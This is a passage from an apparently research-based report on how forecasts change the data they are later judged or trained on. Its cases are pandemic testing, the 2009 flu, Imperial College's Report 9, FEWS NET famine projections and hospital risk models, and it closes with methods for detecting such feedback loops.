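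Besserve and colleagues also fitted the formula to 40 American states and got 3,900 instead of 1,710. With that figure, the second district would settle at 570 tests. Both numbers come from countries and states, so they may not apply to a city district. But they show that the danger of the rule depends on how soon extra tests stop finding many more cases, and that the loop is most dangerous while tests are scarce.

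### How testing shaped the case curves of 2020

Governments expanded testing in early 2020 because they expected the epidemic to get worse, which is also why they imposed lockdowns. Besserve and colleagues examined 13 countries around their first lockdowns. Based on raw case counts, infections before the lockdowns grew at a median rate of 0.20 a day, doubling every three and a half days. After correction for testing, the rate was 0.07 a day, doubling every ten days.

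The number of tests rose exponentially before the lockdowns and then leveled off, which exaggerated both the early growth in cases and the effect of the lockdowns. After correction for the number of tests, the lockdowns still had a clear but smaller effect. An agency that trained a model on the uncorrected case counts would therefore overestimate the effect of the next lockdown.

In England, laboratories mainly tested hospital patients and health workers until 18 May 2020, when anyone with symptoms became eligible for a test. Nightingale, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *The local burden of disease during the first wave*, worked backward from 52,560 deaths to estimate how many cases England would have recorded if anyone with symptoms could have been tested from the start. They estimated about 335,000, compared with the 232,000 actually recorded. Outside London, the curve of recorded cases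 looked flat at the top, while the curve of deaths was smooth.

They estimated that recorded cases included about 10 percent of infections early in the wave and about 25 percent later. An agency that treated the two periods alike could mistake better detection for a surge in infections. The size of the correction is uncertain because it depends on the assumed time between a test and a death. Nightingale and colleagues assumed one week, which gave 45 percent more cases than England recorded, but assuming three weeks gave 135 percent more.

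The share of infections detected also varied, from 7 percent in Leicester to 96 percent in Gloucester. Leicester had the highest recorded case rate in the country even though most of its infections were missed, so high counts don't always result from excessive testing. A rule that sent tests to the places with the most cases would have helped Leicester.

Detection does not always improve with time. *Estimating infection fatality risk and ascertainment bias of COVID-19 in Osaka, Japan* estimates that infections among people aged 60 and over were 13.5 times the recorded cases in the second wave. The gap was smallest in the third and fourth waves and grew again in the fifth, so a fixed correction factor would have been wrong for some waves.

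### The missing cases of American veterans

Even an organization with detailed records of its own patients can miss most infections. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system. *How Many Veteran COVID‐19 Cases Were There during the Pandemic?* (Widanagamaachchi, Callahan and colleagues, 2026) covers about 9 million enrolled veterans from March 2020 to the end of the public health emergency in May 2023. The VA documented 761,132 cases among them.

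The researchers estimated the true number of cases from deaths. If one infected person in 100 dies, for example, 50 deaths imply 5,000 infections. They counted deaths above the normal level because official counts of COVID-19 deaths were also incomplete, and they used different fatality rates for each age group and wave. They estimated 4.17 million symptomatic cases from excess influenza and pneumonia deaths, 5.5 times as many as were documented. When they also allowed for excess deaths from all causes, the estimate rose to 6.39 million, 8.4 times the documented number.

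These figures depend heavily on the fatality rates. With a single rate of 55 deaths per 10,000 infections, the method gives 9.4 million cases, more than the number of veterans in the study. Veterans are older than the general population, so each death among them implies fewer infections. Even the age-adjusted method implied more first infections among Black veterans than there were Black veterans. Widanagamaachchi and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as precise. Some of the missing cases were absent only from the VA's records, because veterans can get care elsewhere.

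The bias differed between groups and changed over time. Early in the pandemic, excess deaths far outnumbered documented COVID-19 deaths among white veterans, perhaps because more of them could go to other hospitals. Later the gap widened among Black veterans. In a model that compared the two groups' documented cases, changes in where people sought care would have looked like changes in infection.

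Widanagamaachchi and colleagues conclude that most forecasts predict "future ascertained cases", not future infections. A laboratory manager needs such a forecast to plan next week's workload, but it can mislead someone planning hospital beds. It can also score well while failing to track the spread of infection. In the two-district example, a forecast of 48 cases for the second district would have been correct.

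### Worry and care-seeking in the 2009 flu pandemic

Official warnings can change case counts even when no agency reallocates tests. In the last week of April 2009, American and international health authorities made a rapid series of announcements about a new strain of H1N1 influenza, and about 300 American schools closed. Google searches for "swine flu" reached their highest level of the year. Laboratories in the national flu surveillance network tested 30,020 specimens that week, up from 3,911 the week before.

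The number of specimens tested grew by a factor of 7.7, and the share positive for any kind of influenza rose from 7.1 to 12.3 percent, a factor of 1.7. Positive specimens therefore increased about thirteenfold, mostly because of the extra testing. At most 4.6 percent of the specimens could have contained the new virus. Stoto (2012) concluded in *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness* that the jump came mostly from worried patients seeking care and doctors sending in samples.

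Surveillance data depend on what patients and doctors do. Their behavior depends partly on news and official reports, which draw on surveillance data. Stoto calls this an "inherent circularity". Early reports described children and young adults as being at especially high risk. In one system of 18 hospital emergency departments, children's visits then rose 19.7 percent in a week, while adults' visits rose 1 percent. Doctors admitted 17.6 percent of the children, down from 23.2 percent, which suggests that many of the extra visits were for mild illness.

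More visits by children lead to more tests and more recorded cases among children, which seem to confirm the original warning. One early study found that children aged 5 to 14 were infected at 14 times the rate of adults aged 60 and over. After comparing several sources, Stoto put the true ratio between children and adults closer to 2 to 1. That figure is uncertain, since in one large survey 28 percent of children and 8 percent of adults reported a flu-like illness in an average month. Children were probably infected more often than adults, but the recorded difference was too large. Meanwhile, health authorities recommended giving children priority for vaccination.

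The autumn wave comes closer to a cross-organization effect. The CDC tracked doctor visits for flu-like illness, while Google Flu Trends, a separate model, estimated flu from searches. Both showed the wave peaking in the South about two months before the Northeast. Stoto argues that both systems were partly measuring local concern, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it seemed. General searches for "swine flu" followed the same regional pattern, and emergency department data from Georgia and Massachusetts, which began in October, varied much less than either system's figures.

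Part of the delay was probably real, because the share of laboratory specimens that tested positive also rose earlier in the South. Worry alone should lower that share by leading healthier people to get tested. Without a reliable count of infections, Stoto could not determine how much of the pattern came from worry.

The evidence from France is clearer because laboratories there identified the viruses. Flu-like illness peaked in the first week of September, but the pandemic virus did not start spreading rapidly until mid-October. Many of the early patients had rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. The French researchers whom Stoto cites attributed the rise in children's cases to heavy media coverage at the start of the school year.

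### The Imperial College model of March 2020

A forecast can also alter a whole country's records by changing government policy. On 16 March 2020, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and his team at Imperial College London released a study known as Report 9. Their model, CovidSim, simulated people infecting one another at home, school and work and in the wider community. Medical Brief's *The Imperial College London study that overnight changed UK govt's COVID-19 strategy* gives the study's best-known results, 510,000 deaths in Britain if nobody acted and about 250,000 under the government's existing plans.

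van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, identify three routes by which Report 9 may have changed the epidemic. They consider the first two well documented and the third more speculative.

The first route was through scientific advice. In early March, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) listed possible measures without saying which goal to pursue. By 9 March it was recommending that ministers choose some combination of measures to slow the epidemic. It first discussed Report 9 on 16 March, and two days later it made a single firm recommendation to close schools. One graph in the report showed demand for critical care rising far above the number of beds, and some SAGE members may not have realized before how large the gap was. The timing is consistent with the report influencing the advice, but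 van Basshuysen and colleagues say only that it possibly did.

The second route was policy. The government changed its strategy the day the report was released and adopted almost all the recommended measures within days. According to Medical Brief, people involved in the decision said the study had helped change the government's position.

But ministers had other warnings. Reuters journalists Grey and MacAskill reported that the government's modeling committee had warned on 2 March of more than 500,000 deaths. Channel 4 News (2020) obtained a paper dated 9 March in which Steven Riley, also at Imperial, estimated that the government's strategy would lead to 1.7 million deaths and urged it to change course. Report 9 clearly influenced the decision, but nobody can tell from this sequence what ministers would have done without it.

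The third route was directly from the model to the public. Newspapers had printed the projections widely, and in many places people cut their contacts before any government told them to. But people were also reading about hospitals and rising deaths, so van Basshuysen and colleagues could not separate the effect of the model from that of other news.

The model's results were particularly sensitive to its assumption about how much social distancing reduces contacts. If the published results frighten people into keeping farther apart, that assumption becomes wrong. Asking people how they behave may not solve the problem. Memon and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which 12 percent of people said they did not wear masks, but observers found that nearly 90 percent did not.

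#### Why later counts cannot score the forecast

The 510,000 deaths were the model's figure for a Britain that took no action. Critics later called the model too pessimistic because Britain recorded far fewer deaths, but that comparison is invalid because Britain did impose lockdowns. Van Basshuysen and colleagues call such a figure a *projection*, a statement about what would happen under given assumptions, rather than a prediction of what will happen. The UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 "undoubtedly saved lives", according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

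If a high forecast always leads the government to prevent the outbreak and a low one never does, no single forecast can be right, as in the earlier example of a response that jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a pair of forecasts can be right, one that the outbreak is certain if the government does not act and one that it is impossible if the government does. Both remain correct whatever the government decides, but only the forecast for the choice it makes can be checked against what happens.

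Report 9 included scenarios with different combinations of measures, so a reviewer can make a fairer test by comparing the outcome with the scenario closest to what Britain did. The test is still difficult because the scenarios left out people's spontaneous changes in behavior. A gap between forecast and outcome could come from those changes or from an error in the model.

Case counts are also a poor check on forecasts, because England was recording only about a tenth of infections at the time and changed its testing rules in May. A perfect forecast of infections would have looked far too high against the recorded cases. Deaths are a better measure because the way they were recorded changed less.

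Another approach is to check the model's inputs. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that, in retrospect, the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020, within the range that Report 9 had explored. Ferguson's own team wrote Report 9, but others can repeat the check. The result also depends on how one treats the data. Besserve and colleagues' correction for testing gave a median doubling time of ten days across 13 countries. Either Britain's epidemic was growing much faster than most, or the correction was too strong for Britain.

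If no outcome could count against a projection, modelers could exaggerate without risk. Van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging models partly by their effects, as one might credit a doctor whose warning persuades a patient to stop smoking, but they say modelers must not build or choose a model for its power to persuade. Exaggeration could also backfire. They suggest that the government's reluctance to impose the short lockdown SAGE called for in autumn 2020 may have come partly from a belief that Report 9 had been too gloomy. If so, Report 9's success weakened the influence of the next forecast.

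### How much direct evidence there is

None of these studies traces one agency's forecast through a change in testing or policy to a measured error in another agency's model. The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Good data from several countries show that testing changes case counts. The 2009 data show that public concern can affect several organizations' systems at once, but news of real cases and official announcements prompted that concern, not a forecast. Widanagamaachchi and colleagues infer that biased counts distort forecasts, without testing a forecasting model.

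Report 9 is the strongest candidate for a spillover. It helped to change British policy, the policy changed the course of the epidemic, and any agency that trained a model on British data from after March 2020 was using data that reflected the change. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), a paper on epidemic forecasting, explains that a model trained only on data from before new restrictions learns relationships that no longer hold once the restrictions begin, which could cause errors. Showing that Report 9 had this effect on a particular model would require an estimate of what the model would have forecast had the government acted differently. As with remdesivir, the mechanism is plausible, but the size of any effect on another agency's model is unknown.

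Missing records often prevent researchers from checking even the first step. Reported mpox cases rose after an international emergency was declared in 2024. *Global mpox outbreak dynamics during and after the 2024–2026 public health emergency* lists wider testing, broader case definitions and greater awareness among doctors as possible reasons, alongside a real increase in infections. The researchers could not separate these effects because countries had not consistently published how many tests they performed.

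## When aid or treatment prevents what was forecast

A forecast of hunger can bring aid that prevents the hunger. The later records are accurate, but they describe a place that received aid, and an agency that learns from them may conclude that the place never needed it.

Suppose the rains fail in 100 similar districts, and each has a 50 percent risk of severe hunger without aid. A warning agency forecasts that risk correctly, and a donor pays for food aid in all 100 districts. The aid cuts the risk to 20 percent, so about 20 districts record severe hunger instead of 50. The donor then builds its own model from these records, and the model estimates the risk in a drought at 20 percent. The donor sends aid only where the forecast risk is at least 30 percent, so it sends none in the next drought, and the risk returns to 50 percent.

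The donor's mistake is to read 20 percent as the risk without aid. The counts are correct, and the donor's model fits its data well. A column showing which districts received aid would reveal the problem but not solve it, because every district in the records received aid in every drought.

The result depends on how much history the donor uses. If it retrains on the latest drought alone, it sees 50 percent and sends aid, then sees 20 percent and withdraws, so the districts get help in every other drought. If it averages over all past droughts, and the first five brought aid, three droughts must pass without aid before the average rises above 30 percent. In the long run the average stays near 30 percent, and the districts go without aid in about a third of droughts. The donor's withdrawals also change the records from which the warning agency learns, which makes this a full, balancing feedback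 loop.

### From a famine forecast to a later record

The best real data on this path come from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government created in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa. Three times a year, its analysts assess current hunger in each area and project it for the next eight months, using a five-phase scale: Minimal, Stressed, Crisis, Emergency and Famine. Households in Crisis either eat too little or get enough food only by using up things they need to earn a living. In Emergency, the food shortages are large and malnutrition is already raising the death rate.

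According to FEWS NET (2025), these forecasts inform US decisions about how much food to buy from American farmers and where to send it. In 2023 the US government bought $2.1 billion of food for more than 45 million people in 35 countries. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) describes how other agencies have written the projections into rules for releasing money. Under a Red Cross plan for drought in Zimbabwe, for example, some early actions start when FEWS NET projects Emergency. One humanitarian official told Devex that FEWS NET had helped a team respond early to the 2021–2022 drought in the Horn of Africa and so prevent widespread hunger. But this is one person's judgment, and nobody measured what would have happened without the response.

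Sometimes nobody acts on a forecast. Seyffer and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis which found that FEWS NET gave timely and accurate warnings before the 2011 famine in Somalia, but that decision-makers did not respond. Those warnings would score well in an evaluation partly because no response prevented the famine.

FEWS NET's later assessments record the result of the aid, and other researchers use them to build models. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) says researchers have trained and tested models on FEWS NET data since at least 2019. A modeler who uses only the phase number can easily miss how aid affected it. For example, FEWS NET's *Mozambique Food Security Outlook Update* (2022) reported that regular food distributions were keeping parts of Cabo Delgado, a province with an armed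 conflict, in the Stressed phase.

FEWS NET adds an exclamation point to an area's phase when the area would probably be at least one phase worse without current or planned aid. In FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2024), the projection for Cabo Delgado was Stressed with an exclamation point in places that aid workers could reach, and Crisis elsewhere. A model trained without the mark would rate the places with aid as safer. A donor that acted only at Crisis or above would then withdraw aid from those places.

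The same problem affects the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of 16 organizations that uses a scale compatible with FEWS NET's. Governments, UN agencies and charities decide the IPC's phases by consensus, whereas FEWS NET's own analysts decide its phases. The Global Food Security Cluster, which coordinates food aid organizations, warns its members that large-scale aid affects the IPC's results in countries such as Yemen, Afghanistan and South Sudan.

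### Why projections of severe hunger run too high

If aid often prevents the hunger that FEWS NET forecasts, its projections should tend to show more severe hunger than its later assessments, and they do. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) compared the two for 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020. The projections were right 84 percent of the time, but accuracy fell sharply as hunger got worse, and the errors tended to overstate hunger. This pattern appeared to be connected with differences in humanitarian response, climate and conflict.

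Bertetti and colleagues examined FEWS NET's nearer-term projections for 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 onward, and found that they were 78 percent accurate. Assuming no change since the last report would have been 76 percent accurate, so most of that accuracy reflects how slowly conditions usually change. FEWS NET was right about 92 percent of the time in Uganda and Cameroon but only 57 percent in Somalia. Its worst results came from the mid-2020 projections, which overestimated the effect of COVID-19 and forecast Emergency conditions in parts of Yemen and Sudan that did not occur.

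Seyffer and colleagues compared FEWS NET with the IPC in Somalia between 2017 and 2025:

| System | Projection matched the later assessment | Projection too severe | Projection too mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET | 61.8% | 26.6% | 11.6% |
| IPC | 64.5% | 22.0% | 13.6% |

The two systems' average phases for current conditions were nearly identical, at 2.26 and 2.28, but FEWS NET's projections averaged 2.43 and the IPC's 2.30. When either system projected Emergency, the later assessment was milder more often than it was Emergency. The comparison slightly favors the IPC, because Seyffer and colleagues scored FEWS NET on projections four to eight months ahead and the IPC mostly on projections two to five months ahead.

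All three evaluations compare a forecaster's projections with later assessments from the same system. Seyffer and colleagues point out that a projection and the later assessment may share data, assumptions and expert opinion. The percentages therefore measure consistency between the two and are not based on an independent count of hungry people.

The over-projection has two possible explanations. Aid may have worked, or analysts may have been deliberately cautious because they preferred a false alarm to a missed crisis. Seyffer and colleagues favor the second explanation. They considered whether projections had triggered aid that made later assessments less severe, but thought a large effect unlikely because few schemes in Somalia released aid on a forecast alone. That argument leaves out ordinary food aid, which was much larger. The World Food Program used to feed about 2 million Somalis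 a month with US money, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

The aid explanation also has a weakness, because FEWS NET's projected phases already allow for the aid that its analysts expect. Aid can make a projection too severe only if more arrives than planned or it works better than expected. A severe forecast that raises new money would bring extra aid, but the monthly total of 2 million people does not show how much of the aid was new.

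According to FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections*, analysts choose the most likely scenario rather than a deliberately cautious one, and they report a "risk of Famine" separately when a worse scenario is credible. They may still lean toward the worse phase in a close case. The IPC's milder projections are not a neutral standard for judging this, because governments take part in the IPC and, as NPR notes, are often reluctant to admit to a famine.

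Forecasts can also be wrong for reasons other than aid or analysts' caution. In late 2019, FEWS NET's projections for Somalia failed because the rains were far heavier than predicted. Random error also pushes the most severe forecasts too high and the mildest too low, because an area is more likely to receive an extreme forecast when the error is in that direction. Both systems showed this pattern in Somalia. Forecasting Emergency more often than it occurs is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that aid worked or that analysts were cautious.

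Better data could separate the two explanations:

| What to compare | If extra aid prevented the hunger | If analysts leaned toward caution |
|---|---|---|
| Aid delivered and aid the forecast assumed | Projections are too severe mainly where deliveries exceeded the plan | Projections are too severe whatever the deliveries |
| The aid mark on the later assessment | Usually present | Often absent |
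| People in need, including those whom aid kept out of Crisis | Close to the projection | Below the projection |
| Similar households that the aid did not reach | As hungry as projected | Less hungry than projected |

FEWS NET already publishes some of the information needed to tell whether aid prevented a forecast outcome. Its 2024 definition of the population in need includes people who would probably be in Crisis without aid. Suppose FEWS NET projects Emergency for a region, with 100,000 people in need, and later assesses the region as being in Crisis. If the assessment has the aid mark and the number in need is still 100,000, aid probably kept the region out of Emergency. If it has no mark and the number is 60,000, the projection was probably too high for some other reason.

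The mark and the count both depend on analysts' estimates of what would have happened without aid. FEWS NET's *Guidance Documents* describe the Matrix, a way of analyzing household surveys that is meant to make this estimate more transparent. An evaluator would still need delivery records for each district and month, and the aid plan as it stood on the day of the forecast. IPC figures cannot supply any missing information because, as FEWS NET (2026) notes, the IPC estimates the population in need differently.

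Backer and Billing's finding about humanitarian response cannot show whether aid prevented what was forecast either. Aid goes where the forecasts are most severe, and forecasts are also least accurate there. Aid and over-projection would therefore occur together even if the aid had done nothing, much as a real outbreak can bring both test kits and rising case counts.

### The interruption of 2025

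In January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET went offline. The Somali Red Crescent had a drought plan whose trigger combined FEWS NET's projections with a rainfall index. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* reports that conditions activated the plan that same month. The Red Crescent and its partners had to consider whether IPC data could replace FEWS NET's.

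Seyffer and colleagues' comparison shows that in some central and southern districts, FEWS NET had projected Emergency or Famine for 20 to 30 percent of months, and the IPC for 10 percent at most. An agency that switched from FEWS NET to IPC projections but kept its threshold would send aid less often to equally hungry people. This would change the later records, and a third agency that learned from them would have no way of knowing that the cause was a change in the data behind another agency's trigger.

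FEWS NET resumed reporting in early May, but its *Global Food Security Update* (2025) gave no phases for areas within countries and no estimates of need. The next update, in late June, still lacked both. FEWS NET relaunched its website that month and promised to fill the gaps in its data. Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts* reported that farmers had also relied on FEWS NET's drought and weather monitoring to decide when to plant.

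The gap removed detailed records of hunger just as a large donor was withdrawing. Those records would have given anyone training a model data on what happens without aid. The interruption is also a poor natural experiment, because the forecasts and much of the aid stopped together.

A smaller gap in the records followed in 2026. NPR reported that FEWS NET had left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular brief on August 14, after the US had cut aid to all three. In Somalia, the number of people the World Food Program fed each month had fallen from about 2 million to 350,000, and those still fed received half rations.

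The State Department told NPR that FEWS NET's coverage has always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. Whatever the reason for the gap, a model trained on the remaining records would have too few examples of places that had lost their aid, which are the cases a donor most needs when deciding whether to withdraw.

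These cuts are not real cases of the aid-withdrawal example. The US government justified its freeze in Somalia by accusing officials there of seizing food aid, and nothing suggests that a model had underestimated the risk. None of the three evaluations examined whether a donor has ever withdrawn aid because of what it learned from districts that were receiving help.

### When one hospital model changes another's data

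The effect of one model on another is easier to see in hospitals, because they record treatments and outcomes for each patient. Suppose a model warns that a patient's kidneys are about to fail, and doctors act in time to save the patient. The record now shows dangerous test results followed by recovery. A second model trained on such records to predict deaths will underestimate how dangerous those results are when there is no warning.

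Researchers used 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to simulate doctors treating patients on a model's advice. They varied how often the doctors followed the advice and how well the treatment worked. They held each model's *sensitivity* at 90 percent, so a mortality model flagged 90 percent of the patients who died. They then measured its *specificity*, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. If specificity falls from 80 to 70 percent, false alarms among 1,000 survivors rise from 200 to 300.

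A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8 to 15 percent specificity. When both models were used at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. The largest loss came from a mortality model's effect on its own data, since retraining it once lowered its specificity by 9 to 39 percent. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when a model was used.

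The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about doctors and treatments, and a hospital rarely knows in advance which assumptions will hold. Each simulation takes place within one health system, so it shows how models can damage each other's data but not that this happens between agencies. An outside agency that trained a model on the same records could face the same bias, and it would be less likely to know which models the doctors had used.

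### Why retraining after treatment adds bias

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain why retraining can do so much harm. A hospital fits its first risk score to patients whom no score has influenced, so the score estimates their risk under ordinary care. Doctors then act on the score. A second score, fitted to the new records, estimates the risk of patients whose doctors have seen the first score. If the hospital replaces the first score with the second, doctors no longer see the first, so the second estimates risk under conditions that no longer hold. Liley and colleagues call this *naive updating*.

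In one example, a score correctly shows that a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. The hospital then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions. Many patients listed as taking the drug had stopped, so the new score underestimates its danger. A similar mistake could lead health officials to abandon flu vaccination because flu had become rare among vaccinated people.

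Repeatedly updating a risk score can make it swing. Suppose a patient's risk is 50 percent without any score, and for every 10 points in the score, doctors give enough treatment to lower the risk by 6 points. The first score is 50 percent, so treatment cuts the risk to 20 percent. The next score is 20 percent, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 38 percent, which becomes the third score. The next two scores are about 27 and 34 percent, and the score eventually settles near 31 percent.

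Liley and colleagues prove that the scores settle only if the response to them is weak enough. If raising the score by one point lowers the risk by more than one point near the balance point, the scores end up alternating between two values. The donor that retrained only on the latest drought is an extreme case, because its aid switched fully on or off at 30 percent.

Scores can misdirect treatment even after they settle. The 31 percent in the example is correct for a patient whose doctors respond to a score of 31 percent, but that patient's risk without treatment is still 50 percent. Suppose a second patient has a 35 percent risk that no treatment can change. A doctor with time to treat only one would choose the second patient, who has the higher score, and the treatment would achieve nothing.

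Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting scores can have worse measured performance once doctors act on the scores, so a hospital might reject the better method. Naive updating is safe when nobody acts on a score, for instance when doctors use it only to tell patients what to expect. Otherwise, a hospital needs some record of untreated risk. It could get one by withholding the score for a randomly chosen group of patients, though this could harm those patients.

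In the aid example, the donor updates naively even though it never had an earlier model, because the warning agency's forecast plays the role of the first score. The donor may not know about that forecast, whereas a hospital that replaces its own score knows there was an earlier one.

### How a harmful forecast can stay accurate

Treatment decisions based on a forecast can also make the forecast look better while patients do worse. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give the example of a medical center that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. It decides to treat only the patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner on average, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though they benefit most from it because their tumors respond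 better.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-tumor patients and 40 of the fast-tumor patients survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, the same number of slow-tumor patients survive, but only 20 of the fast-tumor patients do. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months.

A model's *discrimination* is its ability to rank patients by risk. It is commonly measured as the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because fast-tumor patients were already predicted to do worse, and the policy based on the model made them do worse still. A manager who monitored only discrimination would therefore consider the model a success.

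A forecast that leads to effective aid can instead appear less accurate. Suppose the 100 drought districts have a 50 percent risk of severe hunger and 100 other districts have a 25 percent risk. Aid cuts the risk in the first group to 20 percent, so the original forecasts now rank the two groups in the wrong order. Measured discrimination falls sharply because the aid worked, and a manager might drop the forecasts because of that fall.

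In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze, someone who knows the earlier treatment policy can still use the change in discrimination to tell whether the model helped. If nobody received treatment before and the model now directs it to high-risk patients, a fall in discrimination means that the model helped and a rise means that it did harm. If everyone received treatment before, the reverse is true. This rule does not apply directly to FEWS NET, because some people, but not all, were already receiving aid before any given forecast.

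A loss of *calibration*, the match between forecast and actual rates, shows that something changed. The center's model predicted that 40 percent of fast-tumor patients would survive, but only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes. Helpful and harmful models therefore both lose calibration, so losing it does not show whether a model helped or harmed patients.

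Retraining would restore calibration in both examples, but it would also hide the evidence that the forecasts had changed outcomes. The center's new model would correctly predict 20 percent survival for untreated fast-tumor patients, which would seem to justify leaving them untreated. A second hospital that still gave everyone radiotherapy could train a model on the center's records, get the same 20 percent prediction, and stop treating its own fast-tumor patients.

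## Testing whether a loop exists and how strong it is

A model can stay accurate while another agency's forecasts distort its data, so testing for a loop requires information from outside the model's own records. The easiest tests require nothing from the other agency, but the most conclusive ones require it to change its forecasts at random, which few agencies would agree to without earlier evidence of a loop.

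### What the learning agency can do alone

The hospital network can compare its case counts with a measure that the health department's forecast cannot easily affect. For infections, this could be the amount of virus in wastewater or tests on a random sample of residents. For crime data, a victim survey could serve the same purpose. If recorded cases in the north double after the kits arrive but the amount of virus in the wastewater there stays level, each infection has probably become more likely to be recorded. The Swiss antibody surveys revealed a change in detection in the same way.

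A gap between wastewater readings and recorded cases points to the detection or reporting path but does not show that the forecast caused it, since a new testing rule would open the same gap. The forecast is a more likely cause if the gap opens only in the places and weeks with high forecasts. If the two series move together, detection has probably not changed much, but the forecast may still have changed the number of infections. The comparison cannot reveal this outcome path, because both series fall when people who test positive stay at home.

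The comparison series must also be independent of the forecast and precise. If a city put its wastewater samplers wherever the forecast was highest, their data would no longer be independent. Random samples are often too small to be precise. If 200 of the north's 50,000 residents are infected, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain four of them on average, but could easily contain anywhere from one to eight. A sample that small could miss a doubling of infections. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 40 infected people, which is easy to distinguish from 80.

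Confirmed diagnoses are not a safe substitute. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes an old problem in evaluating medical tests. A test's result can decide who gets a biopsy, so the definitive diagnoses needed to check the test are missing more often for some kinds of patients than for others. A network that checked its model only against confirmed cases would similarly be missing diagnoses wherever test kits were scarce.

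The network can also look for a sudden change in its data when the department launches, changes or suspends its model. It needs only the dates, which may appear in a press release or a contract. If cases jump at the launch in the districts that the model covers but stay level elsewhere, a citywide outbreak is an unlikely cause. A jump that reverses when the department suspends the model is stronger evidence, because few other causes would start and stop on the same two dates. This test requires that no other changes coincide with the suspension, as the aid cuts did with the interruption of FEWS NET. If the data don't change at the launch, the model may have no effect on them, or the effect may build up too slowly to appear as a sudden change.

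A break alone does not show what changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use the example of a music service that predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a database fault fills in zeros for active users. They tested two standard methods of estimating a model's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the true outcomes arrive. One method assumes that the population has changed. Its average error was 0.01 when users' behavior had changed, but 0.16 after the database fault. The other assumes that only the recording has changed, and its error was 0.05 after the fault but 0.41 after the change in behavior. The hospital network must likewise decide whether an outbreak or a change in testing caused the break, and a wrong guess could be worse than making no correction.

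A statistical method called SHIFT can narrow the search. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small drop in average accuracy, such as from 85 to 83 percent, can hide a large drop in one group. SHIFT tests whether any group above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy, then looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. If the north stood out and the number of tests explained the loss, the network would know to ask who had sent the kits, which SHIFT cannot determine. The network would also have to apply SHIFT to the model it used before the kits arrived, because a retrained model may have lost no accuracy.

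### Randomizing without the other agency

The network can measure its effect on the department's data by randomly choosing which districts get a fever clinic first. If the department's published counts then rise more in those districts than in the others, the network's actions are changing the department's data. This result does not show that the department's forecast affects the network, which is the other half of the loop.

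Outsiders have randomized what a large company shows its users. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results each time a participant searched. It collected about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by an average of 42 percent, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Any company that learns from those clicks is therefore partly learning from Google's ranking.

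The measured effect is a lower bound on Google's influence, because some other rearrangement might move more clicks. The influence of a public agency's forecast is harder to measure this way, because residents encounter the health department's forecast as a supply of kits at a test site, which a browser extension can't change.

### Thresholds and staggered rollouts

Many agencies act when a forecast passes a cutoff, which creates a natural experiment. Suppose the department sends kits to every district with a forecast of at least 50 cases. Districts with forecasts of 49 and 51 should have almost the same number of infections. If the network records about 48 cases in districts just below the cutoff and 75 in those just above it, the difference of 27 is an estimate of the kits' effect on recorded cases. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, requires the department's past forecasts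 and its cutoff, but the department does not have to change anything.

The design assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff of 50 and that nobody adjusts forecasts to cross it. If officials round 49 up to 50 for hospitals that complain, the districts on either side of the cutoff are no longer alike. An unusually large number of forecasts just above the cutoff would be a warning sign.

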